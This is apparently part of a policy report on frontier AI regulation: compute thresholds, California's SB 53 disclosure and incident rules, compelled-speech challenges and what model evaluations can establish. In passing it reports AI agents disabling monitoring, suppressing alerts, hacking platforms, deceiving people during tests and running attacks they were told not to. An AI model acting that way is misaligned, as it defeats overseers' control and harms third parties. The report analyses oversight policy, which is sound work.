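The figure of 10^26 comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that no model on the market had reached it at the time, and sees no strong technical basis for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, agree that nobody has found that models become especially dangerous at that level of compute. They accept the use of a proxy, since the law routinely relies on them, but object that training compute is becoming a worse one.

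Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding, and it did better the longer it reasoned. The computation it used while reasoning is not part of its training compute. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that still beat many leading models at the same subjects. A few months later, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks that o1 was probably above the EU's training-compute threshold and that the mini models were probably below it. If so, o1 and o3-mini were on opposite sides of the threshold even though they were about equally skilled in the areas that matter most for cyberattacks.

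Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the same techniques probably made GPT-5 the first GPT model to need less training compute than its predecessor. Developers used to spend about a hundred times more on pre-training, the long stage of predicting text, than on the later stages, called post-training. The new methods made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations and GPT-5 used fewer, a law like SB 53 would not have required a report on what was then OpenAI's best model.

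GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In its analysis, published three days before Newsom signed SB 53, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so those models used less than about 6.3 × 10^25. By these estimates, the law would not have covered most of the best models of the previous two and a half years, although the legislature meant it to cover "the very most advanced" systems.

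Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training could grow quickly because it was a small part of the compute budget. Once it is a large part, any further growth raises the total, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. It estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can count compute consistently. SB 53 settles one of their questions by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, along with the original training run. But developers often use one model to generate synthetic training data for another, and it isn't clear whether the compute used to generate it counts toward the second model's total. It also isn't clear whether to count work that is repeated when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. If future models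 keep learning while people use them, every conversation might count as training, and the total would rise for as long as the model was in service.

The method of counting computation can decide whether the law applies. A developer might plan a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, repeat 0.5 × 10^25 of them after a crash, and use another 0.8 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The total is 1.03 × 10^26, which exceeds the state threshold, but leaving out either the repeated operations or the synthetic data puts the model below it. A developer will prefer the method that keeps its model below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that different states will settle on different methods.

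### Too many models and too few

The number of models above each line is uncertain for the same reasons. Epoch AI lists 33 above the EU's line and another 22 that it cannot rule out, but the newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true figure must be higher by now. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above the state line. In July 2026 Mondaq still counted only "a handful" above it.

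Both groups will probably grow fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the state line by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The handful counted in mid-2026 suggests that the lower end of the 2027 range was closer, though nobody can count models whose developers keep their compute secret.

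A fixed threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models, and it may miss small but capable ones. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned the California working group that both errors could occur together, calling this "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result". Some developers make small, capable models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision and brought the law into line with California's.

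### Measuring danger directly

If compute is only a stand-in for dangerous capability, a law could refer to the capability itself. California tried something like this in an early draft of SB 1047, which would also have covered models below the compute threshold if they had "similar general capability" to models above it. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) called the provision largely unintelligible because the draft did not define the phrase or specify a test for it.

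Naming a test creates a worse problem, because a developer can improve its chance of avoiding the legal duties by testing less. For example, a law might apply to any model able to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview did this in 3 of its first 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a developer that ran the test once would have a 70% chance of seeing the model fail, and could conclude that the law did not apply. If the developer ran the test ten times, the chance of seeing only failures would be below 3%. A developer that ran no test would be the most likely to avoid the duties.

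Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "quite perverse", because the public currently depends on developers to find out what their models can do. They add that dangerous capabilities, if they appear, will likely emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to detect them. Much of the law's purpose is to answer those questions, so it has to apply before they are answered.

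Maldonado would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a capability-based definition. This would help with vague wording, but developers would still have a reason not to look for those capabilities unless someone else ran the tests. Another option is to base the duty to test on a measure such as compute or spending, which a developer can't avoid by not testing, and to base its further duties on the test results. SB 53 works roughly like this for large developers, whose frameworks must define their own capability thresholds and describe the precautions that apply once a model may have crossed them.

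### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to cover large developers instead of particular models. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research has to aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. A bank that spent that much on fraud-detection software would therefore not be covered.

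Some supporters of regulating whole companies rather than individual models compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug company can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound financial product risky, so regulators watch the whole bank. AI developers keep changing their models after release, and some of the risks they create don't come from a model's properties at all. For instance, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A set of small models working together might also be dangerous even if none of them used much compute.

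A company-based law also avoids some awkward definitions. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and lawyers can argue about how much modification is substantial. Under a company-based law, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on whatever it was training, storing or running, and before any major decision likely to increase the danger.

A threshold of $1 billion covers the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every ten days, though some of that served customers rather than research. By the same figures, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, almost as fast as the compute behind leading models, so a dollar threshold would also go out of date. This counts against Ball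 and Ramakrishnan's claim that a spending threshold would need updating much less often than a compute threshold. But the list of companies at the frontier changes slowly, so an outdated figure might do little harm.

Four invented companies show how differently the triggers work:

| Company and model | EU line | State laws | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized firm, $300 million on research, the 3.6 × 10^25 model worked out above | Presumed systemic risk | No duties | No duties |
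| Start-up with no revenue, $3 billion on research, 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties only | Full duties |
| Small firm, $80 million on research, 10^24, dangerous | No duties unless the Commission designates the model | No duties | No duties |
| Large firm, $2 billion on research, 8 × 10^24, harmless | No systemic-risk duties | No duties | Full duties |

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their trigger would miss a small firm with a dangerous model, and that they have no very good answer if such firms become common. They suggest strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack. That may happen soon, because small firms can build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of these only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Separate rules, though,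 govern how to count the compute of companies that modify a model.

This delay also partly justifies covering only the largest developers. If their models reach a dangerous capability first, their reports can give everyone else several months to prepare. That warning is useful to a hospital that can fix its network in that time, but it helps much less against a biological weapon, because six months may not be enough to prepare any defence. A smaller firm that catches up may also have no safeguards, so criminals may first get unrestricted access from a company that was exempt from reporting.

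Covering a large firm whose models are harmless mostly wastes money. If compliance cost the firm $20 million a year, that would be 1% of its research budget, and its reports would be short because it had little to disclose. Its competitors and the public would also learn quickly if it caught up with the frontier. The waste is more serious for the government, whose few technical staff would spend time on reports that contain little.

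Companies might try to avoid being covered by splitting their research between subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating firms under common control as one, and SB 53 does the same with affiliates. An attempt would also be hard to hide, since only a few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. A developer can work out its compute before training, without anyone having to agree on what makes a model dangerous, and the threshold only has to identify companies that deserve a closer look. How accurate it must be depends on what the law requires of developers who cross it. A frontier developer below the revenue line has to publish little more than a contact address, a release date and some facts about its model, so covering one unnecessarily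 does almost no harm. The same mistake would do much more harm if crossing the compute threshold meant waiting a year for a licence.

Legislators can also change the threshold, but each change corrects only one kind of error. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, so raising the state threshold to 10^27 would exempt every model whose compute is publicly known. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover dozens more models and probably still miss o1-mini.

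Governments differ in how easily they can change which models are covered. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, and the AI Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, because amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust it. A recent federal executive order sets up a voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency define the covered models.

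Combining tests does more to compensate for a poor proxy, but the effect depends on whether a company must meet all the conditions or just one. If it must meet all of them, each added condition shrinks the group covered. The states combine compute and revenue in this way for their heavier duties, which protects start-ups but misses the rich one in the table. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine thresholds for compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempt small companies. If meeting any one condition is enough, each added condition expands the group. The EU comes closer to this approach, since the Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then need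 to pass another law. Until it does, the small firm in the table can release its model in California without disclosing the model's capabilities to anyone.

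## What developers must disclose and what disclosure achieves

A company can disclose its procedures, its test results or an account of what went wrong. It can tell the public, a government office, independent researchers or only its customers, and it can do so before a release, after an accident or on a fixed schedule. Outsiders may or may not be able to check its statements. SB 53 combines these choices differently for each disclosure, and the combination largely determines what each can achieve.

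### The duties in SB 53

AGORA's copy of the statute sets out five channels:

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the information | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | The public | By the model's release |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
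| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
| Employee's report | Staff who work on severe risks | Attorney general, federal authorities or managers | None |

The safety framework must cover ten topics, including testing, the security of the weights, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and how the company reviews its precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. A company that rewrites its framework must publish the new version with a justification, so readers can at least see when it weakens a promise.

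The transparency report adds little paperwork for a company that already publishes a system card, a technical document describing a new model, because the statute lets the company include the required information there. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in them. The developer writes the summary itself and doesn't have to publish the underlying test data.

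A report published with a model's release comes too late for anything that happens during development. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the models behind July's break-in at Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model". The summaries of internal risk are meant for the development stage. Developers send them confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. The summaries need to cover only the assessments the developer has made.

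### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

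This list is short. On a plain reading, if a spy copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt.

July's break-in also fits the list poorly. No casualties or billion-dollar damage were reported, so only the clause on deception could apply. It might apply if the agents tricked OpenAI's monitoring, but the company could still dispute that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other incidents in California's lawsuit raise the same problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In June, one agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Unless one of these episodes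 injured someone or met the test for deception, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it.

A narrow definition of an incident spares the state from sorting through trivial reports. But near misses are the most useful incidents to learn from because they happen before anyone dies, and a law meant to produce early evidence should collect them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to ensure, among other things, that developers report enough information about serious incidents.

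The deadlines also have no clear starting point. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both deadlines run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that the statute doesn't define the term. Discovery could mean the day an engineer notices strange entries in a log, or the day three weeks later when a committee agrees on what they mean.

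The public learns little from these reports. California's public records law doesn't apply to them, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary of anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2027. The company that sells the booking assistant could read the summary and still not know whether its supplier had lost control of a model.

### Employees and penalties

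Employees can supply some of what the documents leave out. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe, and reports, that there is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

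In court, a dismissed employee, for example, has to show only that her whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overhears something alarming must rely on California's older whistleblower law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists.

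Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under this statute if it doesn't. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or a court finding that it had lied.

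New York's law is stricter on timing. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. CSIS notes that Illinois also relies on published safety frameworks. Its main addition is a yearly audit.

### How disclosure could change conduct

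Publishing information about a risk reduces it only if someone receives the information, understands it, and can respond in a way that matters to the developer or limits the damage. A hospital's purchasing department can refuse a contract, an investor can sell shares, a prosecutor can sue, and a network administrator can fix a vulnerability. A patient using the hospital's AI assistant to reschedule a knee scan can do very little. She probably doesn't know which model the assistant runs on, a score on a simulated cyberattack means nothing to her, and the hospital chose the software.

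Experts can do the reading for people like her. Whitmer and Rashkovich make this case in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), which compares a summary of training data to an ingredient label. Their best example is child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images, which the public knows about only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset. Disclosure can also work without outside readers, because a developer may fix a problem rather than publish it.

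Restaurant hygiene grades should be an easy case for disclosure, since a customer can read the letter in the window and eat elsewhere. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change, and found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

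The result on illness did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent effect.

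The Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created in 1986, makes factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 40% in about a decade, and investors seem to have been part of the reason. *Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the first published data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. *Information as Regulation* (Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

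It is hard to say how much of the decline the inventory caused. Factories across the country began reporting at the same time, which left no obvious comparison group, and other environmental rules tightened in the same years. Factories also supply their own figures and can stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount. Lori Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this reporting cutoff could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

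The evidence from drinking water is better. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to produce yearly reports on contaminants, but only the larger ones had to mail them to customers. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30% to 44%, and more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Most households can't switch suppliers, so the pressure probably came from complaints, local politics and managers' reluctance to mail customers bad news.

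Disclosure can work, but these schemes had advantages that SB 53 lacks. A kilogram of a chemical is the same at every factory, and a water violation has a legal definition. Under SB 53 each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so a buyer comparing two reports may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. Developers post the reports on their websites, and nobody sends them to hospitals. Researchers could also count illnesses and violations every year, but they can't measure a law's effect on catastrophes that have never occurred.

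### Transparency before the law took effect

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 items, from how they build a model to how people use it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled it since 2023. The first edition scored ten companies, and the best results ranged from 47 to 54 points out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was 37. It rose to 58 in 2024, although developers scored low on risk disclosure that year. It fell to 40 in the latest edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

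Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents this as a significant deterioration, but some of it comes from changes in what the researchers measured. They revised the list of items and scored several companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), in 2024 they assessed only companies that agreed to take part, but in 2025 they had to prepare the reports for six of the 13 companies themselves, including Anthropic's. Companies that volunteer are likely to be more open than those that don't.

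xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* and shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. But companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher on the index. Business customers can demand answers before they sign a contract, so disclosure may need recipients like them, though this inference is weak because the sample includes only four such companies.

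The 2025 edition of the Index appeared in December, just before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it can serve only as a baseline. Even the next edition will be an imperfect test of the law's effect, because the Index counts many things that SB 53 doesn't require, such as information about environmental impact.

### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, California's Office of Emergency Services still had no official reporting system and was accepting reports through the contact details on its website, according to Mondaq. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that month that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

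The first prominent accusation came at the same time, from a watchdog group called the Midas Project. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and at that level the framework called for safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

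OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. Fortune reports that OpenAI also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the same model's safety report.

Disclosure worked up to a point in this case. A small group outside the company compared two published documents, found an apparent contradiction and got an answer. But the company had written the rule, and it offered its own interpretation when accused of breaking it. Only a court could decide whether that interpretation was right, and only the attorney general could bring the case under SB 53.

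Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and other press accounts report that he alleges public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, an older statute on dishonest and unlawful business practices. The accounts don't mention SB 53. Engadget reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, but it could count them differently. He also wants orders for monitoring systems and secure test environments, which would affect OpenAI far more than a penalty of that size.

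The dispute before the lawsuit was largely about information. In September Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. The complaint says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times, published a technical report, paid for an independent one and notified the affected organizations. No court has tested either account.

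If the complaint is accurate, even an attorney general with a subpoena struggled to find out what had happened at a company already subject to SB 53. Daniel Ho, who teaches law at Stanford and led the re-examination of restaurant grades, told Myrow that the lawsuit might produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must give the other its evidence. The public may still not see that evidence if the parties settle before trial.

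OpenAI's position on SB 53 has changed as well. It lobbied against the bill in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the break-in, it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead.

### Vague promises and secrets

A company that can lose a lawsuit for breaking its own framework has good reason to write a vague one. A commitment such as "We apply proportionate safeguards to higher-risk models" is nearly impossible to violate. SB 53 does little to prevent this, since it requires developers to describe their approach to ten topics but lets them choose the level of detail. Newsom himself has said the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

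Supporters can reply that customers and journalists can see when one developer names a test and a threshold while another uses only vague language, and can ask why. California can also say more about what a compliant framework looks like, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the right level of detail among the choices the state faces early on. Too much detail has a drawback, because a company that commits to one test may keep running it after better ones exist. A workable compromise would be to require every framework to name its current tests and thresholds, and let developers change them if they explain why. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to say in advance whether high cyber risk alone triggered the extra protections.

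Detailed disclosure can also help criminals, by explaining how a model breaks into networks, or spies, by describing how a company guards its model weights. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

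Redaction handles the danger reasonably well, but the statute sets up no routine review of redactions, so a company could cite cybersecurity to redact an embarrassing result and probably face no challenge. It would be better to send sensitive material to a government office that can read all of it, as California already does with the summaries of internal risk, but that requires officials who can understand what they receive.

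Trade secrets have so far been a weak ground for refusing disclosure altogether. xAI challenged a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the summaries would expose valuable secrets. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and abstract. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without going to court. xAI also argued that forced publication would take its property without compensation. This argument may be stronger for models built before the law existed.

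### The incentive not to look

Disclosure duties can discourage testing, and SB 53's confidential reports have this weakness. A large developer must summarize "any assessment" of internal risk and report incidents that it "discovers", so one that assesses little and monitors badly will have little to report. Bonta's lawsuit could make this worse by showing other companies that their candid publications can be used against them. According to the Associated Press, his complaint cites OpenAI's statement in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as research it published a month later on how hard more capable models are to supervise.

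The law partly addresses this problem, because a large developer breaks the law if it skips tests described in its own framework. Whistleblowers also help, because employees can report managers who cancel an awkward test that the framework requires. But the developer can still write a framework that promises only modest tests.

American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. SB 53 gives developers no such protection. Adding it for prompt and complete reports would make honest reporting less risky, but it could also let a reckless company avoid punishment by reporting quickly. The aviation programme excludes deliberate violations and accidents, and a version for AI would need similar limits.

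### Compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are more tolerant of laws that make companies give customers facts about a product, and xAI's lawsuit is testing how far that tolerance extends to AI.

AB 2013 lists twelve topics that a summary of training data must address, such as where the data came from, whether it includes personal information and when the developer collected it. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case against it continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts his reasoning that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on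 medical data.

He then had to choose a test. The more lenient one, from a 1985 case called *Zauderer*, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial statements and mainly asks whether the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Bernal thought the law might pass it but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. On that basis he found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training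 data?*

A win for California would not necessarily protect SB 53. The source of a dataset is a fact about a product, but a safety framework is closer to an opinion, because it sets out what a company considers dangerous and how much precaution it thinks is enough. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, partly because the law forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as controversial.

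California would have good replies. Preventing mass casualties is a much weightier interest than satisfying consumers' curiosity, and SB 53 lets each developer state its own view of the risk. The duties to report incidents and release dates would be easier to defend because they concern plain facts. The statute is also severable, so the incident reports and whistleblower protections could survive if a court struck down the framework requirement.

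## What a model evaluation can establish

Much of what developers publish under these laws summarizes test results, so its value depends on what a test can show. Evaluations come in three kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the testers want it to succeed. A tendency evaluation measures what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and account monitoring stop users from getting dangerous help.

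For an attack on a hospital's computer network, a capability test would show whether the model can take over the network when told to. A tendency test would show whether it might attack the network unasked, as a shortcut in some other task. A safeguard test would show whether a criminal could use the product on sale to carry out the attack. The results can differ, since a model that could easily break in may almost never do so unasked, and may still have filters that any persistent criminal can get around.

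### Finding a danger and failing to find one

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI said that in its tests the model had broken out of a web browser's protections and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system. One such success is enough to show that the model can do it. A failure would have been much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers might have given the model too little time, described the task badly or tested the wrong skill.

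A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. If it does, their test will reveal it 60% of the time, and the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the capability. The test would catch 12 of them and miss 8, and the 80 harmless models would pass as well. So 88 models would pass, and 8 of those would be dangerous:

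0.08 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 9%

A clean result therefore cuts the probability from 20% to about 9%, while a positive result raises it to 100%.

The 60% depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can give it more time, better tools, more attempts or a larger computing budget, and they can use a version without the training that makes it refuse. The weaker the elicitation, the less a clean result means:

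| Chance that the test reveals the capability | Danger left after a clean result, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |

A developer could truthfully write "our tests found no dangerous capability" in all eight cases. Readers can't tell which case applies unless they know how hard the developer looked for dangerous capabilities, and even the developer has to guess the percentage in the first column.

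Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt could succeed where the first one failed. Two independent tests that each detect the danger 60% of the time would leave just under a 4% chance that the model is dangerous. But if both tests stop after a day and the attack takes two days, both will miss it. A small number of runs can also mislead by chance. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker can try a hundred times.

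*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least six of those 11 successes as failures.

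Positive results also have limits. Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to the attack, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test shows that these models could take over this network from that starting position. Applying the result to a hospital would require evidence that the hospital is similar enough. False alarms would further weaken a positive result. With a false-alarm rate of 5% in the calculation above, a positive result would raise the probability of danger to 75% rather than 100%.

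### Three assumptions behind a clean result

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true before a clean result can count as evidence of safety. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. They must have chosen proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, that any model capable of the dangerous tasks could also do. And they must have adequately elicited the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.

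These assumptions are more demanding when the model itself might cause harm than when people might misuse it. To assess misuse, testers only need to anticipate the methods criminals would think of and get as much out of the model as criminals could. Testers can even have an advantage, because they can use a version that never refuses while the public gets monitored access to one that can refuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse. To assess harm the model might cause by itself, testers have to anticipate methods that no human would use and find the true limit of what the model can do. The paper offers no way to justify the assumptions in that case.

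Events in 2026 made the first assumption look less plausible. In July, some of the agents in a routine AISI cyber test tried to deceive real people on the internet. The institute's job is to anticipate such behaviour, but it admits in its *Incident Report* that it did not expect anything so extensive or severe. It has since used that incident and similar ones to write new tests, but this method can only find problems that some earlier model has already shown. AISI describes the detection of new kinds of failure as "an urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

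Evaluators can at least state the limits of their conclusions. When METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk, it limited the conclusion to the dangers that the model could automate AI research or could copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. A reader worried about biological weapons can see that the conclusion doesn't cover them. METR also named the conditions its judgment depended on, such as OpenAI having made no risky change to how it trained the model.

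Proxy tasks have improved but can still understate or overstate the danger a model poses. In AISI's earlier simulations, the designers had planted a route for the attacker, and a model that missed it might still have found another way into a real network. Zero Energy removed that weakness. In biology, models helped novices far more in computer-based tests than in the 2025 laboratory trial. A developer that relied on the computer-based tests would have overestimated the danger from novices, which is safer than underestimating it but can still lead to needless restrictions.

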